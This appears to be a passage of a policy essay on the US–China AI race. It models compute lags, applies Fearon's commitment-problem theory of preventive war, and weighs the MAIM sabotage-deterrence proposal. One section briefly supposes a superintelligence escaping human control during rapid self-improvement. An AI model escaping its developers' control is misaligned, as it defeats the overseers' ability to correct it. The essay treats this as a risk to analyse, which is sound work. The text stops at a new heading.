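*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so a given capability would need only a sixth as much compute a year later. At that rate, a country with one-eleventh of the leader's compute would reach the leader's current capability in about 16 months (log 11 / log 6 ≈ 1.34 years).

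The same formula turns a lag back into a compute gap. An eight-month lag is equivalent to a gap of 6^(8/12), or about 3.3-fold.

| Leader's compute advantage | Follower's lag |
|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 8 months |
| 6 times | 12 months |
| 11 times | 16 months |
| 15 times | 18 months |
| 36 times | 24 months |
| 50 times | 26 months |

An 11-fold advantage falls within Anthropic's target range but short of McGuire's. If China had to rely on chips it made itself, at 2% of American production, the lag would be about 26 months. CAISI measured a lag of only eight months. Smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation probably explain some of the difference. American companies also use much of their compute to serve customers rather than to train models.

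The calculation assumes that China's compute stays fixed, that both countries have the same algorithms at the same time, and that an improvement helps equally at every scale. If China doubled its compute each year, the lag would fall from 16 months to less than 12. This could happen even as China's share of world computing power shrank, because reaching a fixed capability depends on how much compute China has, not on its share. China would still have to make its chips work well together. China Daily quotes Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, as saying that domestic chips often use different software systems, which slows developers down.

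Secrecy would lengthen the lag. If each American improvement took six months to reach China, a 16-month lag would become 22 months. Some improvements may also help a country less if it has less compute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient.

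Distillation narrows the American lead, but a laboratory cannot copy a model before someone has built it, so copying alone tends to keep China close behind rather than put it in front. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. That would make sense, since a laboratory can copy only from the outputs it can get, and American companies restrict access to their best hacking models. Stealing a model's weights would have a larger effect, because China could close the gap overnight, at least until the next American model.

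Whether AI-assisted research lengthens the lead depends heavily on whether new algorithms leak to China. If AI doubles the speed of algorithmic progress, efficiency improves 36-fold each year. With one-eleventh of the compute, China's lag then halves to eight months if it gets the new algorithms immediately, but grows if they stay secret. On this arithmetic, Aschenbrenner's insistence on securing the laboratories first looks better than a strategy based on chips alone.

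### What would make a lead decisive

A lead is decisive only if China can neither catch up nor resist, and a lag in months doesn't directly measure either ability. China could stay 16 months behind forever and still be able to defend itself.

Turning a better model into military power takes time. Anthropic expects that a government could field a new capability in targeting, hacking or drone coordination "in weeks, not years". That is plausible for hacking, because the model carries out most of the attack itself. But the government institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated network with no active defenders, and China could repair its systems once it saw the attacks. New missiles, sensors and drones need factories and trained crews. If those took three years to produce, China would have equivalent models well before the weapons arrived, and could have started on weapons of its own. Aschenbrenner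 avoids this difficulty by assuming that superintelligence would speed up weapons development too, but the leads that CAISI and Epoch AI measure are between systems far short of superintelligence.

China's nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle. Neither McGuire nor Anthropic argues that a 24-month lead would let the United States disable them, which would require almost complete success. Suppose, hypothetically, that China had 100 hidden launchers and an American first strike had a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be about 0.6%. Even with a 99.9% chance for each launcher, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one survived and could be used to retaliate. A president considering such an attack would need extraordinary confidence in systems that nobody had ever used in a war. Until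 AI can provide that confidence, an American lead might bring large advantages in hacking, intelligence and conventional war without being decisive.

It might also be difficult to tell when a lead has become decisive. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Other measures are incomplete. Kaplan published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. SPAR found that estimates of the gap between the United States and China vary nearly fivefold depending on the metric.

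Anthropic has already had trouble recognising a much simpler threshold. The threshold, set in its safety policy, is met when AI drives progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the METR assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. If a company and outside experts can disagree about the company's research speed, Washington could easily misjudge a lead over China, whose best systems it cannot inspect.

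### Whether anyone spends a lead on safety

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow their progress enough for work on preventing risks to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He still rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

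Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about a sixth of an eight-month lead.

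But Anthropic's other research continued, so the effect on dangerous capabilities was probably much smaller. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones those capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. On that estimate, Anthropic gave up about 1% of the American lead. Even a complete halt at one company would not stop its American competitors, so Anthropic cannot use up the national lead by itself.

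Anthropic's delay fits poorly with the claim that developers need a comfortable lead over China before they can slow down, because the lead was still short at the time. If American companies are closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals, as Amodei says, much of the pressure to rush comes from inside the United States, and a two-year lead over China would not relieve it.

Waiting periods would probably shrink the lead more. As an experiment, Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for research on improving AI until 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Lifland is more positive, and his group estimates that 14-day waits would delay the automation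 of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks if companies kept them up as AI took over AI research.

Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the same milestone by three and a half to five months, or about half of an eight-month lead. China might not gain all of that time, because its laboratories learn partly from American models and would have less to copy. But a rule that bound only American companies could use up much of the lead, and Lifland estimates that the delay would be far too short to make superintelligence safe.

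## Why China might refuse the leader's offer or act before it

Aschenbrenner expects China's leaders to accept the American offer once they see that they cannot win. But as long as they can still do damage, they could also take preventive action, an attack or sabotage meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Their choice would depend largely on whether they believed the United States would keep its promises after winning.

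### How two governments can miss a deal that both want

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two reasons why governments sometimes fail to reach it. One is that each government knows more than the other about its own strength and resolve, and has a motive to bluff. The other is the commitment problem, in which even governments that understand each other perfectly can fail to agree because one of them will soon be strong enough to break the deal.

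A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how it works. The United States and China divide something worth 1 in every period, such as influence over Asia. The United States would win a war with probability p today and a higher probability p′ from the next period on. The winner keeps everything permanently. Fighting lowers China's payoff by c in every period from then on, and China values each period at only δ times the one before.

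If China fights now, it can expect 1 − p − c in each period, which is worth (1 − p − c)/(1 − δ) in total. If it waits, the stronger United States will leave it only as much as it could get by fighting later, which is 1 − p′ − c in each period. The most the United States can do to persuade China to wait is to give it everything today. Waiting is then worth 1 + δ(1 − p′ − c)/(1 − δ). China does better by fighting now when

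δp′ − p > (1 − δ)c

The left side reflects the coming shift in power, and the right side reflects what China would save by putting off a war. Fearon treats the cost of war as a lump sum, which gives an equivalent condition.

Suppose each side has an even chance of winning today (p = 0.5), with δ = 0.9 and c = 0.3. If the American chance is about to rise to 0.9, the left side is 0.31 and the right side is 0.03, so China fights even though the United States has offered it everything today. If the chance will rise only to 0.55, the left side is −0.005 and China does not fight. China fights when the chance will rise above about 0.59.

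| American chance of winning later (p′) | China's share in each later period | Value to China of waiting | Value to China of fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.80 | 2 |
| 0.55 | 0.15 | 2.35 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Once p′ reaches 0.7, China can expect no gain from a later war, so the United States can take everything. It cannot take more than that, so the last two rows are the same.

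China might act first even if it did not fear an American attack. Fearon explains that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. His example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders were alarmed by Russia's growing military power. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and endanger Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody would have believed the promise, because a stronger Russia would have had an incentive to break it. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

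The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. If the American chance of winning rose from 0.5 to 0.9 in five equal steps, the United States could keep the peace throughout, but only by giving China 92% of the stakes in the first period, 84% in the second and 40% in the third. It could then take everything. An intelligence explosion lasting a few months would leave little time for such concessions.

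A related problem arises when one side must give up a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he might use the islands to press for more, and a costly war followed. The leader's offer would require China to give up its superintelligence project, which might be its only means of resisting later American demands.

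### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is nuclear retaliation. In the example, peace survives even a jump to 0.9 if the damage to China from fighting is more than 0.4 per period instead of 0.3. In Powell's version, war destroys a fraction of what the two sides are fighting over. If they start with even odds and war would destroy more than a third of it, no shift in power can make preventive war worthwhile. A nuclear war between the United States and China would destroy far more than a third.

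A smaller attack might do China much less harm. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that China might try to destroy American data centres and chip factories by hacking or with conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping that the war would stay limited. The United States would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange, so it might not retaliate.

Analysts disagree about how likely a preventive war is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and finds a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more doubtful, because officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it is still theoretical, and because it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. They also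 find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from doing something that looks harmless. But they think the risk would rise if one side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, and they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, note that President Kennedy put the odds of war in that crisis at between one in three and even.

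The model also assumes that both governments know which of them is rising. AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile stockpiles, and Rendall and colleagues warn that each side might enter a war believing it had a good chance of winning. Chinese leaders who thought they were about to close an eight-month gap would see their own country as the rising state. In the model, they would then have no reason to attack, but if Washington agreed that China was rising, the United States would have a reason to act first.

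Finally, the model has only two players, and a superintelligence that escaped human control would be a third. China would have less reason to wait if it thought an American system might escape, even if it trusted Washington completely. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely fast, and that developers would find it hardest to keep control during such rapid improvement.

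### What could make the promises believable

In the worked example, China needs only a fairly small share of the later stakes to make waiting worthwhile. With δ at 0.9, receiving 1 in every later period is worth 9 today. If China kept half of the stakes today, a guaranteed sixth in every later period would make waiting as good as fighting (0.5 + 9 × 1/6 = 2), and the United States would keep the other five-sixths. But such a guarantee is hard to make credible. If China saw only a one-in-three chance that the United States would keep its promise, the promised share would have to be half.

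Congress and the courts might hold a president to the bargain, but they might also be weakest just when China needed them. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people who controlled such an AI system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States too, which would make a coup far more likely.

Fearon also suggests that the rising state could give away or limit some of the sources of its new strength. European powers did something similar in the age of balance-of-power diplomacy, when they expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals make compensating gains. For AI, the closest equivalent is probably compute. The United States could build data centres in China, which China could seize if Washington broke its word. This would protect China's share of the benefits better than access to servers in Virginia, which Washington could cut off in minutes.

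But enough chips to reassure China might also be enough to restart its superintelligence project. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, a stock of chips 36 times too small to train some dangerous system today would be large enough in two years. Meanwhile, the same chips would do less to secure China's position relative to the United States, because American clusters would keep growing. China would need regular deliveries to keep its share of computing power, so it would again depend on American goodwill.

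The two governments could also proceed in stages. China might close one laboratory, receive a batch of medical or energy technology, and then decide whether to continue. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's that rivals can bargain peacefully even over sources of power, as long as each concession changes the balance only slightly. A superintelligence project may not divide into such small concessions, though, because a country that gave up half of its training compute in the first step might lose any chance of winning.

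The stages would also end, and once China had closed its last laboratory, the United States would have less reason to keep its promises. It could partly solve this by first handing over things it could not take back, such as a drug formula or a reactor design. But it could not deliver non-interference in advance, because that promise covers everything a future American government might do.

China could enforce non-interference itself if it kept nuclear weapons that were sure to survive an attack. To allow this, the United States might have to limit its missile defences and submarine tracking. There is some precedent, since in a 1990 joint statement Washington and Moscow gave priority to "highly survivable" nuclear systems to remove the incentive to strike first. According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists also think that stability depends on each side remaining vulnerable to the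 other.

Aschenbrenner's own forecast undermines this guarantee. In *Situational Awareness* he imagines sensors that could find the quietest submarines, and millions of mouse-sized drones that could sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces. If he is right, China would keep its deterrent only as long as the United States allowed. Rendall and colleagues cite a more recent essay in which Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods. If so, China would have a real guarantee, but the American lead would not be decisive, and China would have much less reason to accept the offer.

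Even a secure deterrent would protect China mainly against attack. It would not stop the United States from sending uncensored news into the country, because China could not credibly threaten nuclear war over that. The shared benefits are therefore easier to guarantee than non-interference, which the Communist Party may care about more. China would also have more leverage to demand guarantees before an American victory than after it, which supports Salib's advice to make the trade early.

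### Whether seeking a lead creates the danger

*The Manhattan Trap* accepts, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind an American race: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on those assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project was finished.

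They consider three ways the United States might escape this risk. China might not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but the energy use, supply chains and researchers' activity of such a large project would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a very close race, without the safety margin that a lead is supposed to provide.

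Tighter security would make it harder for China to keep up by stealing from American laboratories, but it would also give China more reason to attack, and a project concentrated in a few guarded places is easier to hit. Aschenbrenner accepts much of this. In a footnote to *Situational Awareness* he predicts "a big incentive" to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters before they produce drone swarms or impenetrable missile defences. His answer is to be so far ahead that the dangerous period is short, and then to make the offer. That would work only if China did not attack during that period and then believed the offer.

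Other critics object that Aschenbrenner presents AI mainly as a contest for national survival between the United States and China. They draw on securitisation theory, which holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority persuades an audience that it threatens their survival, and that the audience will then accept measures it would normally reject. They think his framing helps create the race he predicts, and that he should have presented uncontrolled AI as a danger to both countries. They also doubt that a government could treat AI as a struggle for survival for years and then calmly slow down once it was ahead.

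Mythos Preview alarmed people in Beijing because of what it could do, so framing cannot be the whole explanation. A government may also have good reason to put its own security first. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would build the superintelligence unless an agreement could reduce the 20% to less than 10%.

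They believe such an agreement is possible because the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than one in nine.

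This result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to winning the race alone. If that value were 12, each country would do better by racing, whatever the other did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman assign a low value to winning because they expect a race to bring war, loss of control or the end of American democracy. Aschenbrenner expects a well-managed victory to be worth much more. Fearon thinks two governments should easily reach the better outcome if coordination is their only problem. So if Washington and Beijing keep talking and still fail to agree, that would be some evidence that at least one of them values winning more than Katzke and Futerman suppose.

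Rendall and colleagues warn that in a race, the United States might lose, provoke a war, or build something that nobody can control. They criticise Aschenbrenner for seeming to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without a preventive war, and then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm.

Supporters of securing a lead first can reply that a rival already racing as fast as it can is no worse off for being told it will lose. It might even benefit, because it could stop spending money on a hopeless contest and ask for terms. McGuire makes a similar case for maximum pressure.

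This is a reasonable answer to the charge that an American lead would start a race, but it does not solve the commitment problem. In the worked example, China waits if it expects the American chance of winning to rise to 0.55, but fights if it learns that the chance will rise to 0.9. The news greatly reduces what China can expect from waiting, even though it does not affect how fast China can race.

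China may not be racing to superintelligence. McGuire thinks that fear of falling further behind drives Beijing's AI policy, and cites China's smuggling and distillation as evidence. Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and do not think China is obviously trying to reach superintelligence first. Both views could be right, because a country can compete hard for better models and more customers without a crash programme to build superintelligence. In that case, announcing that China was losing the race to superintelligence might persuade it to start such a programme.

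The danger of preventive action also depends on what kind of lead the United States has. An 18-month lead that left China's nuclear forces intact would barely change the odds in an all-out war. It would give China little reason to attack, but also little reason to accept terms it disliked. A lead that threatened to disarm China would give it much stronger reasons both to attack and to accept such terms.

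### How Chinese officials and experts hear "strength"

In March 2021, at a meeting in Anchorage, Alaska, the senior Chinese diplomat Yang Jiechi told American officials that the United States was not qualified to speak to China from a position of strength. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to make its offer from that position. Yang was speaking partly to an audience at home, and a government may reject pressure in public and give in to it in private. But his remark suggests that Chinese leaders would suffer politically if they accepted terms that the United States presented as the result of their defeat.

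Chinese military writers are also suspicious of arms control. McGuire, who used to work on arms control at the State Department, reports that leading strategists in China's armed forces call it a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They believe that the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions to the United States. McGuire attributes some of this distrust to China never having experienced anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. If China fell further behind under his maximum-pressure campaign, strategists who blame concessions for the Soviet decline might resist arms control even more.

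According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts have said in unofficial exchanges that Washington seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small, and relies on pressure and restrictions when its lead is overwhelming. The newsletter does not name these experts, and they may not speak for the government. But a Chinese leader who shared their view would expect American terms to get worse as the lead grew, and would want to bargain early or catch up. Bessent credited the talks of May 2026 to the American lead, but such a leader would conclude that Washington was willing to talk because its lead had become small.

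Many Chinese observers also doubt that an American promise would outlast the government that made it, and worry that Congress or a later president could undo an agreement after China had made real concessions. Some expect that American politicians might even cite the agreement as evidence that China was hiding something or breaking the rules. This doubt applies especially to the leader's offer, because its promises would have to last through many American elections.

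Checking China's side of the bargain would be difficult too. Some Chinese experts fear that joint testing would let American intelligence services collect information about Chinese companies. Geopolitechs expects China to treat deep inspection of its models, including their weights, code and training data, as a red line. Testing models only from the outside would be less intrusive, but it would not reveal a secret project, so the United States would need another way to find out whether China had given up pursuing superintelligence.

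## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

If China might sabotage an American bid for superintelligence, the United States might do the same to a Chinese one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds on this symmetry to propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat to sabotage any rival's bid to dominate AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, when the paper came out.

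Their plan also covers nonproliferation and competitiveness. Governments would keep advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists, much as they control the ingredients of nuclear weapons. The United States would make more of its own AI chips and welcome more foreign AI scientists. It would keep improving its AI but would not try to get so far ahead that China could no longer resist.

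### From detection to disruption

The process starts with each government spying on the other for signs of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems have taken over AI research completely and are designing their own successors. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls such a recursion the most plausible path to dominance.

A government that found such a project would have reason to stop it whether or not the rival could control the resulting superintelligence. It would first threaten the project and then, if the rival carried on, interfere with it covertly. Open cyberattacks would come next, followed by physical strikes on data centres and, as a last resort, attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the rival several chances to back down.

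Ideally, a government that expected its project to be sabotaged would not start it, so no attack would be needed. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to wreck a project before it can do harm. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and they think critics are wrong to test it against the conditions for nuclear deterrence. But the comparison has an obvious weakness because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

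Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* distinguishes the proposal's prediction from its recommendation. The prediction is that great powers will sabotage each other's superintelligence projects whether or not anyone advises it. The recommendation is that they make this rivalry more orderly, so that both countries can improve their AI slowly and safely.

### How it differs from the other strategies

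Hendrycks and his co-authors reject the lead-first strategy because they think no government could hide a large enough project, and rivals would act before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument and conclude that the two governments should agree to hold back. MAIM does not depend on an agreement, because governments can spy on and threaten each other without mutual trust.

MAIM and the lead-first strategy also require opposite security policies. Aschenbrenner would secure American laboratories against Chinese spies, but MAIM works better if those spies can get in. A government that can see a project is less likely to panic about it, and one that can disrupt it by hacking has less need for missiles. Delaney therefore advises anyone who favours MAIM not to build the strongest defences against state hackers. However, the nonproliferation part of the plan requires laboratories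 to keep out criminals and terrorists while remaining open to Chinese intelligence. That may be difficult if models as good at hacking as Mythos Preview make criminals nearly as capable as state hackers.

The plan can begin without talks, but they have a place in it. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the simplest forms of MAIM need no new treaty, while more stable forms include inspections and enforcement. The two governments could discuss which projects would provoke sabotage and how far each would go in response. They could build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They could also check the location of AI chips and use AI to help inspect data centres. The incident channel they agreed to set up in September 2026 might also be useful. If a large training run failed for no clear reason, engineers might suspect sabotage, and a quick call could help prevent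 retaliation for a software bug.

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments will accept inspections without a strong reason, and they expect the threat of sabotage to provide one. In their view, Washington and Beijing would agree because each could sabotage the other's project. McGuire instead expects China to agree because it has fallen behind.

### Whether a rival could see the project in time

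A government relying on MAIM could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American spies noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips. They conclude that it is racing to superintelligence, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service.

Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but an important advance may come from a better algorithm. DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, which cost much less to develop than comparable American models. Arnold also points out that a dozen or more American laboratories build frontier models, some at several sites, and that a government might spread false information to make its own progress look slower. He expects spying to be easier for China, because American laboratories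 are less secure and Chinese counterintelligence faces fewer legal restrictions.

Khoja and Hendrycks, who is also the editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, replied that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair answer if governments would resort to sabotage even without MAIM, but if they would otherwise hesitate, a doctrine of acting on uncertain intelligence adds to the danger.

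Inspections could reduce the uncertainty, but the threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept them, and without them a government cannot tell when to carry out the threat. David Abecassis raises this problem of circularity in *Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk that superintelligence could kill everyone. A government could threaten other targets, such as ordinary data centres or ones unrelated to AI, but Abecassis thinks such coercion would be unprecedented and that governments would have reason to resist it.

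The problem may be less circular than he suggests. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest data centres take up a lot of space and give off a lot of heat, so a government could find them without the owner's help. It could demand inspections there first and use what it learned to ask for more. That would still leave out small or hidden sites, where a government breaking an agreement would most likely work.

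### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. Abecassis considers this dangerously late. AI that could do this work might improve so quickly that a rival would have no time to respond. A government could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. AI companies constantly try to make their models better programmers, which also makes them more useful for AI research, even if nobody intends it.

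The events of autumn 2026 support Abecassis on this point. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could give only a wide range of estimates for how much the company's progress had sped up. A Chinese intelligence agency would have to judge the same thing from outside. The proposed red line is a higher threshold, since it requires research done without people, but a rival would need to recognize in advance that it was about to be crossed.

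Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence, which would be enough time to interfere. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but no country has taken down the American power grid. Laws that require people to act "reasonably" also influence behaviour without defining every case.

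The power grid is an imperfect comparison. A government knows when it is attacking a foreign grid, and it has no commercial reason to come close to doing so. An AI laboratory, however, could move towards automated research simply by improving its products, and its government might not realise how threatening that looked from abroad. An ambiguous threat of sabotage would then discourage much ordinary AI development, or nobody would take it seriously until the first attack. Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this, since they say early sabotage could itself show a rival what the attacking state will not tolerate.

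Abecassis would set the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres, both of which are easier to monitor than a model's abilities. The world would then give up or delay many benefits of advanced AI, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors want most development to continue. Hendrycks and Khoja come closer to Abecassis's position, however, when they say that better monitoring could support earlier red lines.

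### How much time sabotage would buy

The computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis doubts that sabotaging AI projects would work much better, because operators could notice an attack and switch off the power, and developers could restart training from a saved copy of the model. In the war games he describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both countries' work without stopping it.

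If China destroyed half of the compute available to an American project, the delay would be roughly five months. Better algorithms would make up for the loss in that time if algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimate (log 2 / log 6 ≈ 0.39 years).

| Share of compute destroyed | Delay |
|---|---|
| 11% | less than 1 month |
| 50% | 5 months |
| 59% | 6 months |
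| 70% | 8 months |
| 90% | 15 months |

To wipe out an eight-month American lead, China would have to destroy about 70% of the compute. The actual delay could be shorter if the United States replaced the chips, or longer because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. An attacker might also keep the chips from being replaced. Hendrycks and Khoja believe a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

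Destroying most of a country's compute would be difficult if its owners spread it out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the power needs of a cluster of 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 6 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 5,500 American homes. Twenty such clusters could together train a model in place of a single 100,000-chip site. Even if this cost 30% more, a government that wanted to hide the project could afford it. About 500 data centres around the world already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so the clusters would not stand out.

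Hendrycks and Khoja reply that dispersing or fortifying data centres takes time and money that a country in an AI race would rather spend on research. They also consider the largest sites too big and hot to put underground. Their reply becomes less convincing over time, because each improvement in algorithms lets a smaller, more easily hidden site do the same work.

Even effective sabotage might not deter a government from trying to build superintelligence. RAND researchers have pointed out that a government loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100 and would spend 5 on the attempt. If sabotage did no harm beyond ending the project, the government should go ahead unless sabotage had more than a 95% chance of success. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined government would also have to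 pay for defences. If these raised the total cost to 30, sabotage with more than a 70% chance of success would be enough to deter it.

A threat to punish the whole country would deter more strongly than a threat to one project, but it would also bring the two governments closer to war.

### Strikes between nuclear powers

Michael Mazarr and other RAND researchers criticised MAIM in 2025. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government would study the other's laboratories almost to the point of paranoia and might start a war over ambiguous evidence. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

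A limited campaign would need fewer targets, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the milder measures to leave time for negotiation. Delaney thinks China is much more likely to use cyberattacks than missiles. But the milder measures would probably also cause the shortest delays. If they failed, China would have to choose between accepting the American project and attacking American territory.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller of RAND warns that it is difficult to deter a covert attack by threatening retaliation, because the victim may not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM works regardless, since the project fails whoever sabotaged it. Even so, the victim might retaliate against the wrong country. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American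 AI, because Russia cannot compete in any other way. If Russia attacked secretly while Washington was watching China, a crisis could start between the United States and China even though both had kept to their red lines.

China would take such risks only if it thought an American superintelligence would be decisive. Fearon doubts that it would be, because he expects countermeasures to protect a well-positioned nuclear force. In the same collection, he points out that a country could use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably and keep its controls off outside networks, while an attacker could not test the whole operation beforehand. If China's leaders agreed, they could let the United States finish its project and still be safe from invasion. Mueller answers that their beliefs matter more than the facts, so a mistaken fear of losing their deterrent could be enough to make them attack.

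Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM delays AI by at least six months, though his figures are one analyst's judgements. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then act, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which he treats as the chance of the delay. But he counts China as having acted only if its attacks cause a delay of at least six months, so his figures put the chance of that delay at 42% (0.7 × 0.6). The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down.

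### Whether the threat would speed up the race

A country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack. Mazarr argues that MAIM would therefore reward whoever moved fastest. Arnold describes a similar spiral in which each government expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, and so considers attacking first. Espionage could speed up the race further, because a spy who can report on a rival's model may also be able to steal it.

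However, theft might instead reduce the risk of war. Mueller suggests that China may be content to let the Americans reach advanced AI first, and then to copy their results and put them to better use. A government with that plan would want to protect the American project, since destroying the project would destroy what the government hoped to copy.

Sarah Kreps argues in the collection that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before advanced AI arrives, when governments can easily misjudge each other, and that faster and more open development could be safer. If she is right, MAIM has a different problem, because sabotage that delays superintelligence by a year adds a year of danger. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed is the problem, because competitors neglect safety when they hurry. MAIM looks much better on his view, especially if the two countries use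 the extra time to make AI safer.

So far neither government seems to be behaving as predicted. Mazarr finds that American officials expect to stay ahead, while most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as building the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as the stakes become clearer, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means we can learn little from the absence of threats today about whether MAIM would work.

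### Protecting AI projects instead of threatening them

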